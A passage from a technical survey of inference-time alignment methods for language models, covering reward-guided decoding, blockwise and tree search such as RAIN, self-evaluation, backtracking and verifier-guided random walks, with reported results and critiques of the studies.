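Rashid and colleagues address this by also training the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and label the preferred response's prefix as preferred. Some of these labels are misleading, since a rejected response may have started well. But with enough data, the model learns how often text that starts one way ends up preferred to text that starts another, which is roughly what a value function should capture. In summaries written by a small GPT-2 model already trained on the task, the method's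 average reward was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 2.20 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for reinforcement learning. In dialogue written by Llama-2-7B, it helped much less, raising the average only from −0.97 to −0.88, while best-of-10 reached 0.17. But best-of-10 added nine times the computation of a single response, while the prefix method added about half.

### Learning the value function

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network to predict the expected reward of a response from its prefix, and compare two ways of training it. In the first, the base model generates complete responses, these are scored, and the network learns to predict the final score from every prefix. A single response gives a noisy estimate of a prefix's value, but the errors tend to cancel over many responses. In the second, the network learns to make its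 rating of a prefix equal the average of its ratings after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and to make its rating of a finished response equal the actual reward. The second method can use existing text, without generating new responses.

To steer a response, a program multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $V$ is the predicted expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against divergence one token at a time, which they note differs from the whole-response objective. The token-by-token objective is short-sighted in the same way as the vague opening in the example above.

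Their experiments steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small pretrained model from Google. Steering each token worked well when the reward was the length of the response, but gave little improvement when the reward came from human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of the reason may be that the network predicted human preferences less accurately than the reward model used to train it. Given two finished responses, the network picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

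### Choosing among short blocks

The same network was more useful when applied less often. In blockwise search, the base model writes $K$ candidate continuations of, for example, 16 or 32 tokens, and the scorer rates the text so far with each one added. The program keeps the best and repeats. This method resembles token-level steering when blocks are one token long, and becomes best-of-n when a block is as long as the response. The program can show the user each chosen block immediately.

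Choosing among six blocks at a time produced responses of about the same length, at about the same divergence, as choosing among 50 complete responses. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar reduction in the number of candidates on dialogue prompts when balancing several rewards at once. Choosing among four 16-token blocks at a time did better on the lowest-scoring reward than choosing among 16 responses of 256 tokens.

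However, each choice adds to the divergence. By the bound for best-of-n, choosing a block from four candidates can add up to 0.64 nats, so ten blocks can add up to 6.4, while choosing once among 64 complete responses adds at most 3.2. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues found that larger blocks gave more improvement for the same divergence. Blockwise search did much better than steering each token, but not as well as best-of-n. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, subtracted a penalty for harm from the reward and tried the result in several search methods, and best-of-n again did best. In these studies, guided decoding's more dependable advantage is that it needs less computation.

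### Two small models as the scorer

The formula for $\pi^*$ also works in reverse. If a developer has already tuned a model on human preferences, comparing it with its untuned version reveals the reward that the tuning pursued:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) steers a large model with a pair of small ones, one tuned and one untuned. The log-ratio of their probabilities is a sum over tokens, so it gives a score at every point in the text. If the tuning was optimal, the running total also tracks the soft value of the prefix, so there is no need to train a value function. In practice, tuning is only approximately optimal, and the values describe how the small model would continue, so they may be wrong for the large model.

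The search keeps $W$ partial responses. The large model writes $K$ short continuations of each one, and the search keeps the $W$ results for which the tuned small model's log-probability exceeds the untuned small model's by the most. The search needs only text from the large model, so the large model can use a different vocabulary from the small ones and can be available only through a commercial API.

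In tests on film-review sentiment and summarisation, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each raised the scores of true base models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. AlpacaEval 2.0, a more demanding test, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. A pair of 7-billion-weight models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small models won only about 10% of the time. A weak pair can evidently improve a stronger model's answers. But the large models in that test had already had post-training, and so had both small ones. The "untuned" small model had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

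### Rewriting a complete draft

QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025) introduce in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoids scoring fragments altogether. It starts with a complete response and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current draft.
2. Keep everything before it and let the language model write a new ending.
3. Score the new draft, and accept it with probability $\min\left(1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \times \frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\right)$. Otherwise keep the old draft.

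This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves from draft to draft so that, in the long run, it visits each one as often as a chosen distribution prescribes, here $\pi^*$. The acceptance rule omits the base probabilities because the base model writes the new endings, so its likelier endings already come up more often. The length ratio corrects for longer drafts having more positions to pick from. With drafts of equal length and $\beta = 0.5$, a rewrite that raises the score from 0.4 to 1.2 always replaces the old draft, and one that lowers it from 1.2 to 0.4 replaces it 20% of the time. Accepting some lower-scoring drafts lets the chain leave a mediocre draft that no single rewrite would improve.

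Faria and Smith choose the final answer by majority vote among the drafts the chain has visited, rather than taking the draft with the highest reward. Where answers cannot match exactly, they choose the draft most similar to the others. They tested this on Tülu3-8B-SFT, a model trained on example answers, with 1,024 samples per question. The comparison included a version of the model that had also been trained on human comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

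| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Word problems (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA | General knowledge | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

A plain majority vote, which uses no reward model, already gains 8.8 of the 13.6 points by which QAlign beats best-of-n, so the remaining 4.8 are a fairer measure of what the Markov chain contributes. QAlign's lead over preference training comes from two of the five benchmarks, mostly TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the DPO model was slightly ahead on the other three. Still, a frozen model roughly matched a sibling model trained on 271,000 preference pairs. QAlign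 needs extra computation, and it also takes extra time because each rewrite depends on the one before, so a single chain cannot run in parallel. Neither Tülu3-8B-SFT nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other model in the study, is a base model, so the results do not show how well the method works when most drafts are not answers at all.

### Steering only where it matters

Much of a sentence follows almost automatically from its beginning, so steering every token wastes effort and gives a noisy scorer more chances to do damage. Hu and colleagues steer only where the base model is uncertain. At each step they compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

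$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid \text{prefix}) \log p(v \mid \text{prefix}),$$

which is near zero when one token dominates and 1.1 for an even choice among three. They consult a learned value model only when $H$ exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of about 1.0 worked best across most of their models.

They also changed how the value model learns. Training it to predict the final reward from every prefix gave nearly the same value to every token in a response. They instead required only the average of its values over the response to match the reward, so some tokens could have higher values than others. Steering every token of the Qwen3-1.7B base model with this value model raised its score on ordinary instructions from 1.81 to 5.53, compared with 3.13 when the value model was trained the usual way. For nearly all models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. In most settings,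 steering about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, instead draw more candidates for the early blocks. For a response of four blocks, they might draw six, three, two and one candidates rather than three for each. GPT-4.1 compared the results with text generated without search. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B won 77% of comparisons with this method and 54% with best-of-30 at equal compute. Pythia-6.9B, a much weaker base model, did slightly worse with the new method, at 19% against 22%. Part of the gain must come from searching in blocks at all, but an even schedule generally did worse than the front-loaded one, and a schedule that drew more candidates for later blocks did worse still.

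The two studies disagree somewhat about why. Hu and colleagues also tried steering only the first tokens. This worked fairly well for harmful requests, where the opening words often determine whether the model complies, but it soon stopped helping and made ordinary answers worse. In both cases, choosing where to steer by uncertainty worked better than choosing by position.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, go further at uncertain points. They use the reward model to calculate which token would most increase the reward, insert it, let the language model continue, and keep the best of several attempts. They report their largest gains when an attacker has already written the start of a harmful answer. Good continuations are then rare, and 34% of attacks succeeded even against best-of-64. They tested only instruction-tuned models. Their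 method can also insert words that the language model would almost never generate, so its successes are weaker evidence of what that model could produce.

### Whose preferences are these?

Most of these methods move much of the post-training to a second network, which is trained to supply the preferences. Khanov and colleagues made their reward model from a LLaMA model already trained on preferred responses. Mudgal and colleagues made theirs by training a copy of the PaLM model they were steering. Hu and colleagues' usual value model is as large as the model it steers.

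That network also has more influence over the response than a scorer in best-of-n. In best-of-64, the scorer picks one of 64 complete texts, all sampled from the base model without steering. ARGS with ten candidates per token has $10^{100}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens. Each token is among the base model's ten most likely at that point, but the base model might practically never write the text as a whole. A good result from token-level steering is therefore weaker evidence of coverage than the same result from a small best-of-n search.

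The most informative test here is Hu and colleagues' comparison of true base models with their official instruction-tuned versions. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the Qwen3 base models matched or beat the tuned versions on most benchmarks of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The Llama-3 base models caught up only on harmlessness, and Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a lack of fluency. The main judge was a reward model from the same series as the one used to train the value models, which may have inflated the steered text's scores, although GPT-4o gave similar relative results in a smaller check. The contrast between the families suggests that Qwen3's pretraining made good answers easier to reach, but not that either base model preferred them, because the value model learned which answers to prefer from a reward model.

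## How does a model judge, rewind and rewrite its own text?

Li and colleagues' method, RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), replaces the second network of guided decoding with self-evaluation. Ordinary generation keeps every token it draws, but RAIN treats new text as provisional until it has tried several continuations and compared their scores.

### A tree and two loops

RAIN builds a tree of possible continuations. The root is the prompt plus any text the program has already settled on. Each branch adds a short sequence of tokens, which Li and colleagues call a token set, and more branches can grow from its end. If the text so far is "Astronauts flew to the Moon", one branch might add "in the Space Shuttle" and another "on a huge rocket". For each branch, the program records the probability the base model gave it, how often the search has visited it, its value (its average score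 so far), and its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning).

An inner loop explores the tree by repeating five steps:

1. Select a path. Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each fork until the tree ends.
2. Evaluate the text. Ask the base model about everything written up to that point, and turn its answer into a score.
3. Update the records. Average the score into the value of every branch on the path, and count a visit to each.
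4. Extend the tree. Sample several continuations from the base model and attach them to the end of the path.
5. Rewind to the root, keeping the tree and its records.

The inner loop runs for a set minimum number of rounds, then stops once the most-visited branch at the root has a high enough value or the search reaches a set maximum. Text that scores well from the start therefore takes less time. An outer loop then adds the most-visited branch to the text permanently. The end of that branch becomes the new root, and the inner loop starts again, until the response is complete.

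Counting visits protects against lucky scores, because a single good score can give a branch the highest value, but only a branch that keeps scoring well collects many visits. However, the program cannot rewind past the root, so if the outer loop commits to a bad opening, later searches have to continue from it.

A branch's value in RAIN has the same role as the value function that Mudgal and colleagues trained a network to predict, but RAIN needs no such training because it estimates the value by looking ahead. The search returns most often to continuations that have already scored well, so its average gives more weight to better endings than the expected reward would. The soft value is weighted in a somewhat similar way.

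### The judging prompt

To score a piece of text, the program places it in a new prompt. The prompt for harmlessness begins "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful" and tells the model to consider only the content of the conversation. Next come the text and two options: (A) the response is harmless, or (B) the response is harmful. The text scores +1 if the model chooses "harmless" and −1 if it chooses "harmful".

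Language models can favour one label regardless of what it stands for. The program therefore asks each question twice, swapping the meanings of A and B the second time, and averages the two scores. A model that always answers A gets +1 once and −1 once, which averages to zero, so its bias doesn't affect the search.

The model often has to judge a fragment, which is also difficult for reward models. As the tree grows, RAIN reduces this problem because the text it evaluates extends further beyond the branch it is considering. But the method does not ensure that the model judges fragments reliably.

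### Choosing which branch to explore

A search that always followed the highest value could settle on the first acceptable branch and never try a better one. Li and colleagues adapted a formula from PUCT, an algorithm that Christopher Rosin published in 2011, to balance good scores against unexplored alternatives. At each fork, the program follows the branch with the largest

$$v + c\,u, \qquad u = p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

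Here $v$ is the branch's value, $p$ is the probability the base model gave it, $n$ is its number of visits, and $N$ is the total visits to all branches at that fork. The term $u$ is large for branches that are likely but rarely visited. The constant $c$ sets how much exploration counts, and Li and colleagues used $c = 2$. Before any visits, the formula gives zero for every branch, and the program starts with the most probable one.

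Suppose the program is searching for truthful text. It has visited branch A, "in the Space Shuttle", once, and the model judged the text false. It has not yet visited branch B, "on a huge rocket".

| Branch | $p$ | $v$ | $n$ | $u$ | $v + 2u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | $0.6 \times 1/2 = 0.3$ | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | $0.3 \times 1/1 = 0.3$ | 0.6 |

The search explores B, although the base model gives A twice the probability. If the model judges B true, B's value becomes 1 and its total rises to 1.42, compared with −0.15 for A, so the search visits B again. If B keeps scoring +1, the search does not return to A until the two branches have had 14 visits combined. If the model judges B false, B's total falls to −0.58 and the search goes back to A, where it looks at a longer continuation.

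### Sharing scores and adding branches

Each evaluation costs time, so RAIN also uses it to update similar branches. Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained network that turns sentences into embeddings, supplies a measure of how close two branches are in meaning. If the similarity between a branch and the one just scored exceeds a threshold, the program counts the score as a fraction of a visit. That fraction is $w = 0.2 \times \text{similarity}$, and for a new score $s$ the update is

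$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{n v + w s}{n + w}, \qquad n_{\text{new}} = n + w.$$

If a branch has one visit and a value of 1, and another branch with a similarity of 0.9 to it receives a score of −1, then $w = 0.18$ and the first branch's value drops to 0.69. This makes the search slightly less likely to explore a paraphrase of text it has just rejected.

If all the branches at a fork are bad, searching among them for longer will not help. RAIN therefore samples an extra branch when the existing ones have low values and nearly the same meaning. Li and colleagues call this dynamic node addition.

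### Results on sensitive questions

The main tests used questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, many of which invite harmful answers. Li and colleagues compared RAIN with a single ordinary sample and with the response the base model rated best out of 500 complete samples. GPT-4 classified each final response as harmless or harmful. All three models in this table are base models, and the first column of figures shows how often each model's own harmfulness judgments agreed with GPT-4's.

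| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Harmless, one sample | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

For LLaMA 30B, RAIN reduced the share of harmful responses from 17.8% to 3.0%. The gains for the 7B models are much smaller and less certain. Li and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, but every harmlessness rate in the table is consistent with 202 questions. If so, RAIN made 30 more of LLaMA 30B's responses harmless but only ten more of LLaMA 7B's, and the smaller gain could plausibly be chance. On GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, RAIN did about as well as ordinary sampling.

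A model could become harmless by refusing everything, so GPT-4 also rated helpfulness. RAIN left helpfulness roughly unchanged for the larger models and reduced it slightly for the smaller ones. Some of the published examples are flat refusals, but others are more useful. In one, a user asks for a music producer's home address. Ordinary sampling produces a street address, while RAIN produces a reply that the model doesn't have the address and that the producer's website may list contact details.

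Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA 30B by reinforcement learning, once with human feedback and once with feedback from a language model. They found RAIN's harmlessness rate comparable to both, if not better.

Ten people who had not worked on the paper checked GPT-4's grading of responses from LLaMA-2 13B, another base model. They saw the responses in shuffled order and rated 89.5% of the ordinary ones and 96.6% of RAIN's as harmless. GPT-4 rated 91.1% and 98.3% as harmless. The people were slightly stricter, but RAIN's improvement was about seven percentage points in both sets of ratings. This makes it unlikely that RAIN was merely producing text that GPT-4 happens to rate highly.

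### Why 500 samples helped so little

Random sampling almost certainly produced harmless responses, but the model failed to pick them out. In Li and colleagues' figures, LLaMA 7B already gives a harmless response 64.4% of the time. Even for a question that gets one only 1% of the time, 500 samples would include at least one with a probability of 99%. These figures do not fit well with their suggestion that random sampling fails because the space of possible responses is too large.

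Its accuracy of 52% explains why. If a judge were right 52% of the time about harmless and harmful responses alike, and the program returned any response the judge approved, the share of harmless responses would rise only from 64.4% to about 66%, however many samples the program drew. The same calculation predicts 95% for LLaMA 30B, whose accuracy was 81%. The measured figure was 88.1%, so the larger model probably approved harmful responses more often than its overall accuracy implies, at least for some questions.

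RAIN used the same judge and did better, probably in part because it combines many judgments of overlapping text before committing to a few words, so individual mistakes matter less. It can also drop a bad continuation before building on it. But the 7B results also allow another explanation. RAIN starts with the most probable branch at each fork and continues to favour probable ones, which might make responses somewhat safer even if the judgments were worthless. Li and colleagues do not report a run with random scores, which would separate the two effects.

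Self-evaluation accuracy rose with model size, from 60% for LLaMA 13B to 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues justify self-evaluation partly by citing earlier work in which language models gave feedback about as good as people's, but their own measurements show this does not hold for small base models. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the judged responses were harmful. If they were ordinary LLaMA 30B samples, a judge that always answered "harmless" would have been right 82% of the time. The improvement from selecting among 500 samples is better evidence that the 30B model could tell some good responses from bad ones.

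The search took far less time than drawing 500 samples. RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation for LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times for LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times for LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller slowdown to larger models being safer. This fits the stopping rule, since text that scores well early needs fewer rounds.

### Is the alignment "entirely self-contained"?

Li and colleagues conclude that a frozen model's capacity for alignment needs no outside knowledge or data. RAIN does avoid human preference labels, but people write the prompt that sets its aim, and a different prompt sets a different aim. With a prompt for judging whether a film review was positive, the share of positive reviews from LLaMA 7B rose from 62.1% to 82.1%. The base model contributes an ability to recognise text that meets a description, so this rise is not evidence that it already preferred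 to write positive reviews.

The film-review result also shows that how useful a model is as a judge depends on the question. The same 7B model was close to guessing when it judged harm, yet RAIN gained 20 points on sentiment. A review's wording usually makes it clear whether the reviewer liked the film, while judging harm can require working out what someone might do with an answer.

Sentence-BERT is a second outside component, but probably a minor one. Li and colleagues removed parts of RAIN one after another and tested LLaMA-2-chat 13B on prompts designed to force harmful responses. The full method failed on 19% of prompts. The failure rate rose to 22% without similarity updates, 25% without dynamic node addition as well, and 27% without the exploration term too. Removing the two steps that use Sentence-BERT embeddings therefore raised the failure rate by six percentage points. The comparison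 does not include the same model without RAIN, so it does not show how much the basic loop of judging and rewinding contributed.

That test used a chat model, as did several others. Li and colleagues report that RAIN made chat models harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts, though they did not test attacks designed to get around RAIN. They also used LLaMA-2-chat 13B for TruthfulQA, where the share of truthful answers rose from 69.2% to 74.1%. With ordinary generation, the model claimed that the platypus has no backbone, and RAIN corrected this. In another example, RAIN removed claims about the magical effects of a circle of salt, but wrongly added that salt "cannot be used to create circles or other shapes". Post-training had already shaped both the text and the judgments in these tests, so they give little evidence of what a base model can do alone.

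The results on sensitive questions avoid that problem because they came from true base models. GPT-4 only graded the finished responses, so the search did not depend on it. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's: a large enough base model, given a written criterion, can judge its own text well enough to guide a search towards responses that meet the criterion.

### Reruns by other researchers

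Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran RAIN on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a comparison for their own method in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*. They changed the judging prompt to ask whether a translation was accurate and kept RAIN's default threshold of 0.8, which a branch meets if nine in ten of its judgments are favourable. RAIN made translations of passages of Chinese fiction much worse.

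| Translation from Chinese into | Ordinary generation | RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 58.5 |
| Russian | 86.3 | 66.3 |
| German | 89.0 | 67.4 |

The figures are translation quality scores, where higher is better. In the English translations, the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language rose from 10.5% to 37.2%, which usually means the model left out or added content. RAIN generated about 13,400 tokens for each translation of a passage of at most 1,024 tokens. Using a trained reward model to choose among 60 complete translations raised the English score to 91.0.

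This may be partly because fragments are hard to judge. An unfinished translation omits most of the source passage, so it is unclear how a model should answer when asked whether the translation is accurate. ARGS, which also scores unfinished text but uses a reward model, fell to 64.0 in the same test. Long translations are also very different from the short answers to sensitive questions on which RAIN did well.

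RAIN was also much slower than in the original paper. On long responses to questions from Anthropic's dataset, Wang and colleagues measured 1,930 seconds per response for RAIN and 8 seconds for ordinary generation, so RAIN took about 240 times as long. Their setup probably explains some of the slowdown, because ARGS took 45 times as long as ordinary generation in their test but only 1.9 times as long in Khanov and colleagues' own test on a smaller model.

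Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, found ratios between these extremes: 8.9 for a Mistral chat model with 7 billion weights, 20.0 for Llama 3 with 8 billion, and 22.6 for Vicuna with 7 billion. They suspect RAIN is slower on chat models because these write longer responses. Longer responses would raise the ratio only if RAIN's time grew faster than the time it is compared with. This can happen because each self-evaluation covers all the text so far, so RAIN needs more computation per token as the response gets longer, unless the program reuses earlier computation.

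They also tested safety on versions of the same three model families that other developers had tuned to remove refusals. Without a safeguard, these models gave unsafe responses to every unsafe request in five categories, such as violent crime and hate. With RAIN, the Vicuna model still gave unsafe responses 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the category, and the Mistral model 38% to 65%. The Llama 3 model did so about 85% of the time in four categories and 40% for hate. A much simpler method, adding one example of a refused request to the prompt, led to fewer unsafe responses than RAIN for every model in every category.

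Both reruns came from researchers presenting a competing method, and neither used a base model or a model with more than 8 billion weights. Weak results at that size are consistent with the original paper, in which 7B models could barely judge harm, so these studies did not test the 97.0% result for LLaMA 30B. But the comparison with a single example in the prompt is still a serious practical objection, since an example adds almost no computation and RAIN multiplies the computation needed for every response.

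### Methods that followed

Later researchers have kept the idea of correcting text during generation but changed how it works. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups RAIN with DeAL, which also treats decoding as a guided search, and TreeBoN, which combines a search tree with best-of-n sampling. The method in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) also uses written principles and a frozen model, and is explicitly intended to be more efficient.

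Training can also reduce the computation needed for each response. Li and colleagues suggested generating responses with RAIN and training the model on them, so that it would no longer need to search. In *Reflect* (2026), the model reasons about a written set of principles before and after it drafts a response, and the results can similarly be used to train later models.

A model can be trained to rewind its own text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to produce a reset marker when its response is becoming unsafe, and then to start again. The model can still see the rejected text while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake, but the user sees only the new version. The method allows one reset per response, and the second attempt is almost always safe. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) argues that a complete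 restart discards good text when the problem appears late. Its models instead learn to output the number of preceding tokens to delete. Both methods change the model's weights, so their results do not show whether a base model could do the same without this training.

*REWIND* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty, rather than a judgment about harm, to decide where to rewind during mathematical reasoning. It finds the point where the entropy of the next-token probabilities is highest, then goes back to an earlier point where entropy began to rise sharply. On 500 MATH problems, a Qwen2.5-Math model reached 77.6% accuracy this way, compared with 72.6% when it rewound to random points, much as QAlign does. Rewinding only to the point of highest entropy gave 74.2%, perhaps because entropy peaks after the reasoning has already started to go wrong.

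## Why can rewinding beat starting again?

Rewinding saves work because it keeps the good text that came before a mistake. Suppose a response has ten blocks, and each block the base model writes has a one-half chance of being acceptable. If a program samples whole responses until all ten blocks are acceptable, it needs $2^{10}$, or 1,024, tries on average, which is 10,240 blocks. If it instead checks each block as it arrives and redraws only the blocks that fail, it needs two draws per block on average, or 20 blocks in total.

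Part of this saving comes from checking early, and part from keeping the acceptable blocks. A program that checked every block but discarded the whole response at the first failure would need ten acceptable blocks in a row, which takes 2,046 draws on average. Checking early therefore cuts the work by a factor of about five, and keeping the acceptable blocks cuts it by a further factor of about 100.

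The calculation assumes a perfect judge of unfinished text and no dead ends, so that every acceptable beginning has an even chance of being followed by an acceptable block. Neither assumption holds for real text.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a beginning that looks acceptable but cannot lead to a good response. Suppose the task is to write exactly four round brackets that pair up properly. Only two strings qualify, and this tree leads to both:

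```
(
├── ((
│   ├── (((    dead end
│   └── (()  →  (())
└── ()
    └── ()(  →  ()()
```

A judge that checks only for unmatched closing brackets would accept `(((`. But three brackets are open and there is room for only one more bracket. A program that can redraw only the last bracket will keep producing `((((` and `((()`. To balance the brackets, it has to delete the third one as well.

Ordinary language has dead ends too. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked a small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". The standard method for such constraints blocks every token that breaks the rule and never goes back to change earlier ones. In one of the resulting stories, Vicky wants to buy "two hamburgars". Every token passed the check, but after the model wrote "hamburg", the rule blocked the normal ending, "ers".

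### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge accepts every good block but also 5% of bad ones. If half of the blocks the model writes are bad, about 95% of accepted blocks are good. Every block is then good in 61% of ten-block responses, but in less than 1% of 100-block responses.

Errors can build up even if the scorer never lets bad text through. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and all strings without a c are equally good. The scorer correctly rules out c but overrates any text that ends in a. If it does so by 10%, a program that follows the scores picks a about 52% of the time instead of 50%. After 100 letters, a string of all a's is almost 14,000 times as likely as a string of all b's, although the two should be equally likely.

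A scorer can also be accurate but late. In another of their examples, the model writes 0s and 1s, more 1s are better, and the score for a text ignores its last digit. The score doesn't help the program choose the next digit, so a program that only moves forward does no better than the base model without guidance. One digit later, the score shows whether the choice was good, but the program can use that information only if it can go back.

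### What a prefix checker makes possible

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a checker that accepts unfinished text exactly when some continuation would meet the requirement. A perfect one would reject `(((`, so a program that used it would never enter a dead end.

They prove that without such a checker, some tasks with very simple rules take exponentially long. In one task, a model writes $D$ binary digits, and the number of 1s must be even. The model's last digit makes the number of 1s odd after every possible beginning (the first $D-1$ digits) except one. The program does not know which one, so it can only try the $2^{D-1}$ beginnings one by one.

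In another task, each digit determines whether to include a number from a list, and the included numbers must add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection is easy, but finding a correct one is a version of the knapsack problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. A perfect prefix checker would make the task easy, but it would have to solve the same problem to judge each beginning, so researchers train approximate checkers instead.

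### Experiments with brackets and code

Botta and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on strings of 32 properly paired round and square brackets. Round brackets were more common in training, so the researchers tested the model on unfinished strings of 25 to 31 brackets, most of them square. They collected strings in which the model made a mistake, cut each one just before the mistake or a few brackets earlier, and had the model continue from there.

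| Brackets erased before resampling | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Redrawing only the wrong bracket often failed, evidently because the text just before a mistake made the mistake more likely. But the last row probably overstates the benefit of rewinding. The model had at most seven brackets left to write, so erasing eight always removed part of the user's prompt, which a search normally has to leave alone. The researchers also told the program where the mistakes were.

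A more realistic test used a small checker, trained on the model's internal activity, on 10,000 new prompts. When the checker detected a mistake, the program erased four brackets, chose four replacements by greedy decoding and then resumed sampling. It could do this up to four times per string. The average number of errors fell from 240 to 179. When the program sampled the replacements instead, it made 246 errors, so rewinding alone did not help.

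Rewinding did better on code. CodeLlama, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, wrote test cases for a short Python function, and Botta and colleagues counted the distinct correct ones as a share of the 800 they requested. Ordinary sampling with the best settings scored 66.0%. Rewinding raised this to 71.4% with about 3% more generated tokens, and greedy rewriting made almost no difference. With a checker that gave random scores, rewinding reached only 66.3%, so the choice of when to rewind mattered. With a perfect checker it reached 71.9%, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the model rather than the checker. The improvement over ordinary sampling is not much larger than the variation between runs. It was clearer when the function had a misleading name, such as "add" for a function that appends an item to a list, where rewinding raised the score from 60.6% to 71.0%.

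### A random walk that can go backwards

Checking each token can distort the mix of answers even if the checker is perfect. Suppose a model writes three binary digits at random, and the string must contain a 0. Seven strings qualify, so each should appear one time in seven. But the checker allows 1 and 11, because both can still lead to a valid string, and after 11 it forces a 0. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. This matters if the aim is to sample from the target distribution of guided decoding, but not if any single valid string will do.

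Rohatgi and colleagues correct such distortions with an algorithm called VGB, which treats generation as a random walk on the tree of possible texts. Let $g(y)$ be the score of a text $y$. When the goal is to meet a requirement, $g(y)$ estimates the probability that the base model would meet it by continuing from $y$. When the goal is a high reward, it estimates the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the continuations, as in the formula for soft value. At each step, the program either deletes the last token or adds a new token $v$, choosing at random in proportion to these weights:

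$$\text{delete: } g(y), \qquad \text{add } v\text{: } p(v \mid y)\, g(y, v).$$

Suppose the current text scores 0.4, but the average score after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is 0.1. The program then deletes the last token with probability $0.4/(0.4 + 0.1)$, or 80%. If every continuation scores zero, it always deletes the last token.

Overrating an unfinished text does less harm here than in forward-only generation. The inflated score makes the program more likely to enter that text, but also more likely to leave it by deleting the last token. The scores of unfinished texts cancel out, so in the long run the program visits each finished response $y$ in proportion to $p(y)\,g(y)$. These proportions are exactly right if the scores of finished responses are exact. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced the original version of this walk in 1989 to turn approximate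 counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them.

### What the walk guarantees, and at what cost

The main theorem assumes exact scores for finished responses, and scores for unfinished texts that are within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of their true values. The error $\varepsilon$ need not be small. At $\varepsilon = 1$, for instance, any unfinished text could have a score twice as high as it should be, or half as high. For responses of $H$ tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution of finished responses comes within any chosen distance $\delta$ of the target after roughly

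$$H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

steps, ignoring some slower-growing factors. Larger scoring errors make the search take longer, but the program can still get as close to the target as it likes. A run may end on an unfinished text, so the program may need on the order of $H$ runs to output a response, or about $H^3$ steps in total. A known modification reduces the total to about $H^2$.

The walk needs so many moves because it often goes backwards. With exact scores, the average score after one more token equals the current score, so the program is as likely to delete a token as to add one. It therefore takes $H^2$ moves on average to reach a length of $H$, or a million moves for 1,000 tokens. Adding or deleting whole sentences or other blocks reduces the number of moves, but makes each move harder to choose.

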